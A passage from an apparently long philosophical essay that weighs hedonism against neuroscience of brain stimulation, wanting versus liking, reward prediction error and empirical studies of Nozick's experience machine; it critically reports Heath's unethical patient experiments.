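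To test whether the current simply set off a compulsion to press a pedal in a small, bare box, Olds made rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day and 12 on the fourth, before they had received any current that day, so they remembered the current and went looking for it. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to get it, and put up with far more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would to reach a meal. In Olds's account, which HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces, hungry rats that met the current on the way to their food stopped there and never went on to eat.

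Some of these rats seemed never to get enough stimulation. One with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But a rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times in an hour when it had the pedal for one hour a day, and only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. If pressing is a sign of pleasure, whether permanent pleasure is possible seems to depend on where the electrode is placed, with a difference of a few millimetres being enough to matter.

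How fast a rat presses is a crude measure even of how strong the reward is. In one area, rats pressed as fast for a current of 10 microamperes as for one of 150. Olds thought the rate depends on how many reward cells the current reaches, so a stronger current would make no difference once it reached them all. In the middle of the hypothalamus, turning the current up could make rats press less, because it also reached cells with the opposite effect.

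Many psychologists of the time thought that reward was only relief from an unpleasant drive such as hunger. Olds argued that his experiments refuted this, since the rats worked to increase stimulation rather than reduce it. He also saw some support for the older, hedonistic idea that animals seek pleasure as well as avoid pain. The experiments do show that the rats sought the stimulation, but their behaviour could not establish whether they did so because it felt pleasant.

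### What patients said

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into patients' brains in 1950. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* describes his most notorious case, a 24-year-old man known as patient B-19, who had a history of epilepsy, depression and drug abuse. Heath gave him a device to stimulate his own brain. B-19 stimulated his septal area 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 900 and 1,500 times in two others. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth towards others and sexual arousal, and he protested whenever the staff took the device away.

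This looks like what Smart had in mind, but a second patient's description is more ambiguous. A chapter by the neuroscientist José Delgado, reproduced in HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, describes a man with narcolepsy who used a small stimulator for seventeen weeks while a counter recorded how often he chose each site. He pressed the button for a septal site most. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which would have been a reason to press it however it felt. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath concluded from two patients that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

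Heath's evidence is hard to trust, partly because of how he got it. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath used the electrodes to try to make him heterosexual, and stimulated him while he had sex with a prostitute Heath had hired. Heath declared this a success, but a later review of his work cast doubt on the claim. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused him of working without controls and reading what he wanted into the data. A patient in B-19's position also had good reason to say what his doctor hoped to hear.

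Heath's other patients fared badly too. Most came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, and he left electrodes in some of them for years. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* notes that patients with schizophrenia felt pleasure during stimulation but gained little from it as a treatment, and that complications such as infections and seizures were common at first. In another experiment, which the Tulane group published in 1963, a 35-year-old man had electrodes in eight brain structures, and the experimenters kept changing which ones his lever and button controlled. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* treats this as an obvious case of mind control. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, found that press and professional accounts almost always praised the programme for nearly twenty years, until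 public criticism began in the early 1970s.

Later cases don't depend on Heath. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations, though never orgasm. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene and developing a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator from her, then demanded it back. Her behaviour doesn't seem like a sensible pursuit of the best thing in life.

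Doctors have since used deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver a continuous current. In 2008, Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues reported using it on the nucleus accumbens, a part of the reward system deep in the front of the brain, in three people with severe depression that no other treatment had relieved. Soon after the current came on, one patient said he had never seen Cologne cathedral and planned to visit it, which he did the next day. Another wanted to take up bowling again. Both patients reported new desires to do things, but neither described a rush of bliss.

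In 2012, Matthis Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety who did feel something like bliss when his nucleus accumbens was stimulated. As his doctor raised the voltage, he reported more and more happiness, until at the highest setting the ecstasy felt almost out of control and his anxiety shot up. They settled on a lower setting. Before he went home, he asked to be made a little happier, and the doctor refused. His case is better evidence for Smart's assumption than the rat experiments, because he described how the feeling changed with the voltage. It also suggests that raising the voltage increases pleasure only up to a point, at least in someone who can still be frightened by what is happening to him.

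As a treatment, deep brain stimulation has a mixed record. According to The New York Review of Books, its side effects include pathological gambling in previously thrifty people and overwhelming libido in older patients. Clinical trials reveal little about pleasure because they usually measure symptoms. For example, *Innovative perspectives in limbic surgery using deep brain stimulation* summarises a 24-week trial of stimulation in the accumbens or a nearby part of the cortex for schizophrenia, with a reported 25% improvement in symptoms.

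Electrodes can produce pleasure in people. But people who kept pressing the button also described frustration, anxiety and a wish to be rid of it. It isn't obvious why they would feel this way if they were pressing it for pleasure.

### Wanting something without liking it

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure of a reward. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, believed this too until his experiments changed his mind. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes how he came to divide reward into two processes. "Wanting" is the pull that makes an animal seek something out, and "liking" is the pleasure of having it. He puts both words in quotation marks because he thinks both processes can occur without conscious feeling.

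To test the idea, he needed a measure of liking that didn't depend on what an animal chose or how much it ate, so he used the faces that animals make at tastes. Human babies relax and lick their lips when given something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when given something bitter. Rats react in similar ways. Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, explain that the experimenter runs a solution straight into the rat's mouth through a small tube, so the rat doesn't have to want it or go and get it. The experimenter then counts the rat's reactions on video, scoring sticking out the tongue and licking the paws as liking, and gaping and rubbing the chin as disgust.

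Several findings suggest that these faces are more than reflexes to sweetness and bitterness. A rat short of salt shows liking for a very salty solution that normally disgusts it, and a rat that has felt sick after a sweet taste gapes at that taste the next time. In each case the taste stays the same but its value to the animal changes. Rats whose forebrains have been surgically disconnected still make both kinds of face, but their reactions no longer change with hunger or experience. A facial reaction is therefore much better evidence of liking when it changes with the animal's needs and experience.

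With this measure, Berridge could change dopamine and see which process followed. The main results, with some from people, are:

| Intervention | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying nearly all dopamine in rats' brains | Rats stop eating altogether | Reactions to sweetness stay normal |
| Current in rats' lateral hypothalamus | Rats eat over four times as much | No increase, and if anything more disgust |
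| Drugs that block dopamine in people | Less desire for more food, cocaine or heroin | Ratings of pleasure don't fall |
| L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, in people | The size of the surge tracks desire for more of the drug | Ratings of pleasure don't rise |

The result with the electrodes matters most for Smart's argument because they stimulated the hypothalamus, as Olds's rats had done by pressing a lever thousands of times an hour. Berridge ran the electrode experiment with Valenstein, Heath's critic. They found that the current didn't make sugar more pleasant, though it could still have felt pleasant in itself. The experiment does show that when an animal pursues something more vigorously, we can't infer that it feels more pleasure.

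Some drugs for Parkinson's disease, which act directly on dopamine receptors, can cause the same split between wanting and enjoying. At least 15% of patients who take them, especially at high doses, develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex or pursue a hobby. The compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce the dose. According to Berridge, these patients want to gamble more but don't seem to enjoy it more than they used to, and many find the wanting disturbing. In a laboratory experiment, cocaine addicts worked for infusions of the drug and chose them over salt water even when the dose was too weak for them to feel anything. A reward can apparently be strong without producing any felt pleasure.

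Liking seems to depend more on opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) reports that morphine raised people's ratings of how much they liked a reward and their willingness to work for it, and that an opioid blocker lowered both. But in one experiment amphetamine, which raises dopamine, also made people report more liking, and an opioid blocker suppressed this effect. Perhaps extra dopamine sometimes triggers opioid activity, which would explain why the two processes are so easy to confuse.

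A sceptic can object that nobody knows what a rat feels when it licks its paws. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling and that only a verbal report is good evidence for one. Berridge answers that we aren't certain of other people's feelings either, and that people are often wrong about their own. But his reply creates a problem for anyone using his results to design hedonium, because if liking can be unconscious, maximising liking reactions might produce any amount of liking that nobody feels. In another experiment he cites, thirsty people who saw happy faces too briefly to notice them drank more and offered to pay more for a drink, although their reported mood didn't change. Few hedonists would say that the faces made those people's lives better.

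### Small places where pleasure grows

Researchers have also searched the brain for sites that control liking, by injecting tiny amounts of a drug into rats at one site after another and counting their liking reactions to sugar. The first such "hedonic hotspot" is in the nucleus accumbens, and Castro and colleagues put its volume at about one cubic millimetre. An opioid injected there roughly tripled liking reactions. Elsewhere in the surrounding region, the same drug made rats eat two to eight times as much as usual, but at most sites it didn't change their liking. In a "coldspot" at the back of the region, it made them eat more but like the food less.

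A second hotspot, of about 0.8 cubic millimetres, lies in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens. It is the only known place where damage turns liking for sweetness into disgust. Other hotspots are in the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula and the brainstem. The areas that produce wanting are much larger than any of these hotspots, which may be why electrodes produce wanting so easily. Olds estimated that his electrodes excited cells within at least half a millimetre of the tip, whatever their function.

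Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, reported another hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, an area beneath the accumbens that receives signals about smell. They injected three drugs, on different days, into the inner part of this area in thirteen rats and then gave each rat a weak sugar solution. An opioid raised liking reactions to 173% of their level after a dummy injection in the same rats, the peptide orexin to 183%, and muscimol, which quietens nerve cells, to 198%. In twelve other rats, they injected the same drugs into the outer part, a millimetre or two away. None of the drugs increased liking, and the opioid cut it to 61%.

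Rats that received the opioid in the new hotspot also showed signs of extra activity in two of the older ones, which fits the idea that the hotspots work as a network. This evidence is weaker because neither increase remained statistically significant once Murata and Berridge corrected for comparing 22 regions.

None of the drugs produced liking reactions before the sugar arrived. They made a pleasant taste more pleasant, but didn't seem to produce pleasure by themselves. If other hotspots work the same way, a designer couldn't leave a mind in bliss just by switching one on. The mind would also need something to enjoy, such as a real or simulated taste. The effects are also far from any maximum. Murata and Berridge used weak sugar water to leave room for the reaction to increase, so a doubled reaction might be no stronger than a rat's usual reaction to strong sugar water. Three times as many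 tongue movements also may not mean three times as much pleasure, so Knutsson's question about the units of pleasure applies to rats as well as to hedonium.

### Why a constant reward stops surprising

Even if someone found the right place to stimulate, the pleasure might not last. People often get used to good fortune, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the examples of lottery winners, who are not generally happier than other people and take less pleasure in everyday events, and of foods that become less pleasant as people eat more of them. He connects them with a quantity from the theory of learning, the reward prediction error:

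δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the current reward and V is the total future reward the learner predicts. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error δ is positive when things go better than predicted and negative when they go worse, and the learner uses it to correct V.

Suppose a mind receives a reward of 1 at every moment and γ is 0.9. At first it predicts nothing, so the error is 1. As it learns, V rises until it equals 1 + 0.9V, at V = 10. From then on the error is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, because the mind fully predicts the reward it still gets at every moment.

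| Situation | r | V | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward begins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Halfway through learning | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Learning is complete | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| The reward then doubles | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| The reward stops instead | 0 | 10 | −1 |

To hold the error at 1, a designer would have to keep raising the reward as the mind learned, to 2 when V reached 10 and to 11 when V reached 100. Varying the rewards wouldn't solve this, because once a mind predicts correctly on average, its good and bad surprises cancel out.

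This matters to a hedonist because there is some evidence that momentary happiness depends on the prediction error, δ, rather than the reward, r. Robb Rutledge and colleagues had people gamble for small sums and asked them after every two or three rounds how happy they were. Gershman reports that recent prediction errors strongly predicted their answers. People who won a modest amount were happier if they had expected less. On the simplest reading, a mind in a constant state of maximal reward would feel much as it did before the reward began, and it would feel terrible if anyone ever turned the reward off.

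That reading goes too far. Small wins in a game are a narrow sample of human pleasures, and in Rutledge's data people's expectations also affected their happiness, apart from any surprise. Chronic back pain still hurts when the person can predict it perfectly, so predictable pleasure might also keep feeling good, at least in a mind designed for that purpose. Gershman proposes that an agent that chooses its own goals should pursue expected prediction error instead of reward, so that it gains nothing if it cheats by making everything rewarding. Someone designing a blissful mind would have good reason to leave that safeguard out.

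An electrode might also escape adaptation by a different route. A reward enters the formula as r, and learning can cancel it by raising V. But a current that drives the cells that carry the error signal might produce a large δ directly, whatever the mind had predicted. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that cocaine does something like this. In his model the drug adds an amount D to the error, and the error can never fall below D:

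δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

If D = 1 and there is no other reward, the first expression is 9 − 10 + 1 = 0 when V reaches 10. An ordinary reward would stop having any effect at that point. But with the drug the error stays at 1, so the brain keeps learning that the drug is better than expected, however good it already expects the drug to be.

Experiments have counted against this model as an account of cocaine. If the drug always came as a surprise, rats that had already learned that one signal predicts cocaine should easily learn about a second signal presented together with the first. In a 2007 experiment by Leigh Panlilio and colleagues, the rats learned little about the second signal, as if they already fully expected the drug. An electric current might still surprise rats every time, but the months of steady pressing by Olds's rats don't show that it did, because rats also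 work steadily for food pellets that they fully expect.

Even an electrode that escaped adaptation might not maximise pleasure. The cells thought to carry the error signal use dopamine, which changes wanting much more reliably than liking. Rutledge's gamblers were happier after good surprises, but dopamine may not have been the cause, since a good surprise has many other effects in the brain. A permanently high signal might make someone keep wanting something without ever enjoying it.

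### If the target was always pleasure

In existing brains, the most powerful reward and the greatest pleasure can be quite different states, in different places and with different chemistry. This undermines Smart's use of the rats. It also means that an obvious test for hedonium, how strongly the minds resist leaving their state, is unreliable, because a mind with an intense want to stay would easily pass even if it felt little pleasure. A designer who selected minds by this test might create vast numbers of minds like the woman who begged her family to take the stimulator away.

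A hedonist can accept all of this, because hedonism holds that pleasure is good, not that reward is. If electrodes in the hypothalamus mostly produce wanting, the sensible response is to put them somewhere else, and the hotspots are places to try next. The man's request for a higher voltage suggests that direct stimulation can feel very good. A hotspot may need a pleasant sensation to work on, but engineers could supply that too. The argument for filling the future with pleasure requires only that some physical state produces more pleasure from the same resources than ordinary life does, and nothing in these experiments makes that unlikely.

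*Are wireheads happy?*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander under the pen name Yvain, challenges Smart's picture by pointing out that someone could pay a surgeon for an electrode and end up desperate to keep the current on without being happy. But Alexander adds that a designer who aims purely at liking may end up with much the same thing, using an electrode in another place. Stimulating liking instead of wanting doesn't answer people who object to the blissful mind because it knows nothing and does nothing.

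## The experience machine and what people choose

The blissful mind lacks memories, company, activity and knowledge of the world, and people may object to it because any of these is missing. Robert Nozick's experience machine supplies at least the appearance of all four. Its users experience having friends, careers and hard decisions to make, and their lives can feel as meaningful as they like. If people still object to life in the machine, their objection can't be that it would feel empty.

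### Nozick's two versions

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book while you floated in a tank. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. Inside, you would believe that it was all really happening. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't need to stay out to look after them.

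Nozick described the machine again in *The Examined Life* (1989), this time without breaks. You enter for the rest of your life and forget having entered. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. He also made the question more precise, since almost anyone would prefer the machine to a life of torture. He asked whether life in the machine would be the best life, or tied for best, as it should be if only experiences matter.

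Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in. We want to actually do things, not just seem to do them. We also care what kind of people we are, and he thought that someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, for example. Finally, the machine would confine us to a world no deeper than people can build. He then imagined more machines to meet these objections. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world whatever your own efforts would have produced. He thought people would still refuse, because the machines would be living their lives for them.

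The machine also differs from Smart's electrode in that its user is wrong about nearly everything. Smart's operator knows where his pleasure comes from, and the blissful mind may have no beliefs about the world at all, so neither need be wrong about anything. An objection to being deceived therefore applies to the machine but not to the blissful mind, while an objection to losing contact with the world applies to both.

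The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a 2021 study by Kelly Inglis that tested a case much closer to the blissful mind. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether a future in which machines give every sentient being a constant heroin-like high, with no virtual world, was a good one that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3% said yes. Some may have pictured boredom or squalor, which the case rules out. Asking about everyone's future also invites moral judgements, which is a problem for a test of what is good *for* people, but much less of one if the question is which future would be best.

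### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

Even if most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, it doesn't follow that reality is good for people in itself. The quickest argument from the experience machine against hedonism relies on this inference. Most people also value wealth, perhaps only as a means to other things, and someone who doesn't care about it needn't be making a mistake.

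Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, sets out a version of the argument that is at least valid. If only experiences matter to well-being, most people who hear about the machine will want to sign up. Most don't want to, so something besides experience matters. This would count against any theory on which well-being depends entirely on mental states, including the preference-hedonism that made sense of why Freud refused painkillers, since the machine could give him clear thoughts too.

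The problem is in the first premise, because people want things other than their own well-being. Hawkins would refuse the machine because she would never find out what happened to the people she loves. She thinks that knowing is usually good for her, but she would want to know even if it weren't. If we wanted to count only the refusals that people make for their own good, we would already need a theory of well-being to identify them.

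A more careful argument treats the refusals to enter the machine as evidence. Many people seem to care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation may be that reality is good for them. This inference to the best explanation is weaker if other explanations are also plausible. If people refuse because they distrust machines or dislike change, their refusals are weak evidence of what is good for them.

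Nozick wrote that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important, so his case doesn't rest on what people want. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, therefore reads the question about plugging in as a way to prompt the intuition that life in the machine would not be best for someone. Hedonism implies that it would be best, so if the intuition is true, hedonism is false. This argument is also valid, and it doesn't depend on what anyone would choose. But we still need a reason to trust the intuition, and whatever makes people reluctant to plug in might also produce it.

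### Who refuses, and what they say

For decades philosophers mostly took it for granted that people would refuse to plug into the machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 version to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) refused. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, used a shorter description and found that 71% refused. Most people refused in both studies, as Nozick predicted, but the minorities who did not (16% and 29%) were larger than he seems to have expected.

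Weijers also asked the students to explain their answers. About 34% of those who refused gave reasons that conflict with the terms of the case, such as a worry that the machine would break down or fail to deliver the promised experiences. Psychologists call this imaginative resistance. He thought another 10% had added things that Nozick never described, for example by calling the machine scary or unnatural. That classification seems unfair, since Nozick himself gave the artificiality of the machine's world as a reason for refusing. And 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a reason a hedonist could give.

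Even so, these mistakes can't explain most of the refusals. Excluding the 34% and the 10% still leaves about 37 refusals to 13 acceptances, or nearly three to one.

Some students refused because they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside. Guido Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) tests whether philosophers' training protects them from such errors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality either resisted the terms or embellished them, compared with 39% of laypeople. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Philosophers' answers to different versions of the case were also only slightly more consistent than laypeople's.

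Someone might also refuse to plug in because they doubt they would survive. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide", and the machine has to erase your memory of entering it. It might need to erase much more, because a person of ordinary talents who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would find it very odd unless the machine had changed how they thought of themselves. But this doubt about survival can't explain the whole intuition against plugging in. Bramble points out that if someone plugged you in while you were asleep, there would be no decision for the machine to erase, and it still wouldn't seem best for you.

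Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives equally pleasant experiences, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill does away with the frightening tank and electrodes. It also leaves its users in the real world, with their real friends, and changes only how they feel about it, so someone who cares about reality has much less reason to refuse it. Because both things changed at once, we can't tell from the experiment whether people had minded the equipment or the loss of reality. When Hindriks and Douven offered a pill that improves people's general functioning instead, 89% would take it, so few people objected to pills as such.

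### Waking up in the machine

If people care about reality, they should want to leave the machine as well as stay out of it. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along. *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes the explanation the students read: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." They could return to their real lives, or stay connected and forget the conversation.

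De Brigard used three versions, and 24 students read each one. The first did not describe the student's real life. In the second, the student was really a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, and in the third, a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality in the first version, 13% in the prison version and 50% in the Monaco version. In groups of 24, those percentages correspond to 13, 3 and 12 students.

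The 13% figure is the best known of these results, and writers often cite it as the share of people who would leave the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does so without mentioning the prison. But the figure represents only three students, and a person can value reality a great deal and still not want to live in a prison cell. De Brigard also never asked his students Nozick's original question, so their answers can only be compared with the usual refusals to enter the machine by using a different group of people.

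De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. People show it when they keep a car they would never buy today, or vote for whoever already holds office. If this bias also shapes answers about the machine, people refuse to enter because they think they are outside, and refuse to leave when they imagine being inside. When De Brigard stressed to students that life outside would be nothing like the life they had known, 59% chose to stay connected. Basil Smith ran a similar version with a more varied group from two countries, and 71% chose to stay. De Brigard still holds this explanation, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds that people also dislike taking risks.

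Status quo bias probably explains some of the refusals, but it doesn't explain why 13 of the 24 students in the first version chose to leave. They would lose everyone and everything they had ever known, and they knew only that their new life would be real. A hedonist with a bias towards the status quo would stay. Perhaps these students were curious, or had no firm opinion, since about half would also have left if they had all chosen at random. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, complains that participants in these experiments had to choose the machine or reality, and couldn't say that they didn't know.

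Weijers saw that reversing the case also shifts the bias without removing it. He wrote a new version about a stranger named Boris, who has just found out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked about 80 students which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on everyone else, and 55% chose the machine.

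Weijers reached this version in steps, and the differences between them are more informative than the final figure. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, gives the size of each:

| Change to the case | Extra share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Removing distractions from Nozick's version | 16 points |
| Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 points |
| Having the stranger spend half his life in each place | 12 points |

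Only the last change targets status quo bias alone, and it accounts for 12 of the 40 points. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias, since the reader isn't giving up their own life. Either way, status quo bias explains less than the usual summary of De Brigard's experiment suggests.

The majority in favour of the machine doesn't show that people are hedonists either. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the machine offers Boris a far more enjoyable life. Someone could value reality for its own sake and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's students also seem to have weighed the two, since far more of them chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was life in Monaco. Stevenson similarly thinks that people answer these questions by calculating trade-offs, and that their answers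 don't show which things they value for their own sake.

Weijers concluded that his version gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. That seems about right, though a hedonist still has to explain why the other 45% thought a stranger should give up a vastly more enjoyable life for a real one, even after Weijers had removed as many distractions as he could.

### Missing people more than missing reality

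Leaving De Brigard's machine would also mean losing every relationship one seemed to have. Smith suggested that people chose to stay because of this loss, not because of a general dislike of change. In 2018 Weijers tested the idea on American adults whom he recruited and paid online. He offered 140 of them a permanent place in a machine with vastly more enjoyable experiences and improved versions of their favourite people, and 42% thought that accepting would be best for themselves. Among another 101, whom he told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% thought so.

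The machine offers the same simulated company in both cases, but only in the first are the real people still outside. Participants in that case may have felt guilty about abandoning their families, despite the instruction to ignore how others would be affected. Or they may think that being with the people they love is good for them in a way that being with perfect imitations isn't. If so, the result counts against hedonism, because the imitations would be at least as pleasant. It also suggests that much of what people value in "reality" is particular people. Still, nearly a third of the second group refused the machine, even though their families were gone either way.

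Weijers also found that people were more likely to plug in if they were more interested in virtual reality or had felt more depressed in the past week. Those who said they led purposeful and meaningful lives were somewhat more likely to stay out, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. He described the exercise as fishing, since he had tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests. The depression result at least makes sense, because a depressed person has less pleasure to give up outside the machine.

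### Two lives that feel the same

Several philosophers have tried to rescue Nozick's argument by removing the choice of whether to plug in. Roger Crisp, who is sympathetic to hedonism, suggested comparing two complete lives that are identical from the inside. Hawkins retells his case with twins, Molly and Polly. Molly lives a wonderful life and dies at 100. Scientists take Polly away just after her birth and connect her to a machine, where she has exactly the same experiences as Molly and also dies content at 100. A hedonist has to say that the two lives were equally good for the women who lived them.

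Polly never decides anything, so neither her attachment to the status quo nor ours can have much influence. Both lives are already over, so nobody needs to worry about the machine breaking down. Eden Lin adds that since the two lives differ only in their connection to reality, any difference in value must come from that.

Rowland tested this kind of comparison on 81 people, using a modified version of the Boris case. Boris has had half his best experiences in the machine and half in real life, and he will be equally happy and live equally long whichever he chooses. Of the 81, 73 said he should choose real life. Seven of the other eight either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

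The questionnaire had no box for "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist should give. Rowland replies that participants explained their choices in writing, and only one of the 73 said that the lives were equally good. Most wrote that reality matters in itself. He adds that indifferent participants should have ticked the two boxes about equally often.

This last point is doubtful, because even people who are almost sure that hedonism is true have a reason to pick reality when a real life would be as pleasant as one in the machine. Suppose someone is 95% sure that reality adds nothing to a life, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it adds 10 units of value. Reality is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units to her on average, so she would choose it if the two lives were equally pleasant. But if the machine offered even one more unit of pleasure, she would choose the machine.

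Critics call this the freebie problem, and it means that Rowland's 90% shows which way people lean but almost nothing about how strongly. Nozick's original question was a better test of strength, because anyone who refused was giving up a great deal of pleasure. An experimenter could combine the two by starting with equally pleasant lives and making the machine more pleasant in steps until each person switched. The participants' written reasons are better evidence than their choices, since someone who was only hedging wouldn't normally write that reality matters in itself.

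Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have another reply. They think we prefer Molly's life because it is morally better, and mistake this for its being better for Molly. Her discoveries and kindnesses help other people, while Polly's help nobody. The twins case is also morally distracting because the scientists steal a baby. Shelly Kagan's case of a happy businessman has the same fault, because his family and colleagues deceive him for their own gain.

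We can remove the moral differences by imagining two hermits who each spend forty years charting the stars and then burn their charts. One works under a real sky and the other under a simulated sky that a computer started showing him by accident. Neither helps or wrongs anybody. It still seems plausible that the first hermit's life went better for him, but this is much less obvious than with the twins. De Lazari-Radek and Singer may therefore be partly right, although the hermits also have no friends, and friends may matter for reasons unrelated to morality.

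Other hedonists accept that the intuition is about well-being but doubt that it is reliable. Matthew Silverstein argues that we have learned to want contact with reality because people who want it tend to end up happier. Crisp suggests that evolution favoured early humans who valued honesty, because they were harder to deceive, and those who valued achievement, because they hunted better and gained more food and status. On both accounts, people mistake a sign of value for value itself.

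Bramble asks how wanting contact with reality would make that contact seem *good* for people, including strangers. He also asks which intuitions about well-being would survive if an evolutionary history were enough to discredit them. This second question is a serious problem for hedonists in particular, because evolution presumably shaped our attraction to pleasure at least as much as our attraction to honesty. The same argument would therefore discredit the intuition that pleasure is good.

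A hedonist can also change the theory, as Fred Feldman has proposed, so that a pleasure adds more to a life if the person takes it in something true. Polly's pleasures are mostly in things that never happened, so on this view her life is worse than Molly's. But two pleasures that feel equally good can then differ in value, which is the same difficulty Mill had with higher pleasures.

### When other people share the illusion

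The user of Nozick's experience machine is alone with simulated friends. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp imagines a machine that connects everyone to a single virtual world just like ours, where people make their own choices, talk to one another and work together. Crisp thinks a deep friendship in that world might be worth as much as one in ours. Climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro would take the same planning, skill and nerve as climbing the real one, and the mountain would be just as independent of the climber's wishes.

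If so, people in a machine can have nearly everything on a typical objective list, including friendship, achievement and understanding. Crisp concludes that the distinction between real and virtual may not matter to well-being. He adds that anyone who thinks it matters has an objection to many theories besides hedonism. A theory that values friendship and achievement, with no condition on where they occur, would also allow that the best life might be virtual. He thinks hedonism's real weakness, if it has one, is that it leaves out goods other than pleasure, an objection philosophers could make long before Nozick.

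Nozick thought a shared illusion "may not be as objectionable" as a private one, but he still objected to it because he wanted people to share something actual. Many people who would hate to discover that their spouse was a simulation might be only mildly upset to discover that their house was. Weijers's participants fit this pattern, since they became much more willing to plug in once the real people had gone.

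Crisp's case therefore weakens the appeal to physical reality, but it does little to defend the value of the blissful mind's life. A shared virtual world contains other people whose lives one can affect, and facts one can discover or get wrong. The blissful mind and a universe of hedonium both lack these things. Someone could accept everything Crisp says about Kilimanjaro and still think that such a universe lacks almost everything that makes virtual lives good.

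### A machine that changes what you want

Philosophers often take the experience machine as an argument for desire theories of well-being. Suppose Molly and Polly both want to visit Japan. Molly goes, but Polly is in the machine and only seems to go. Polly's desire is frustrated, although she never finds out, as are most of her other desires. A desire theorist can therefore say that her life is worse without claiming that reality has any special value.

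Hawkins notes that Polly's ignorance could also explain what is wrong with her life. She separates the two explanations by imagining four lives that differ only in whether one desire comes true and whether the person ever knows:

| Does the desire come true? | Does the person know? | Desire theory | Theory that values knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Worse | Better |
| Yes | Yes | Better | Better |
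| No | No | Worse | Worse |
| Yes | No | Better | Worse |

Polly is in the third row, where both theories give the lower ranking, so we can't use her case to decide which is right. A theory could also assign value to both things, or to neither, as long as it assigns value to something outside the mind.

The experience machine is also a problem for desire theories. Some people want to plug in, and a desire theory implies that doing so would be good for them. Bramble finds it highly intuitive that plugging in wouldn't be best for a person, yet doubts that he himself wants contact with reality for its own sake. If his intuition is right about people like him, frustrated desires can't fully explain why the machine is bad for them. A desire theorist can reply that the machine is best for anyone who really wants it when fully aware of the alternatives, much as hedonists reply that it is best for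 everyone.

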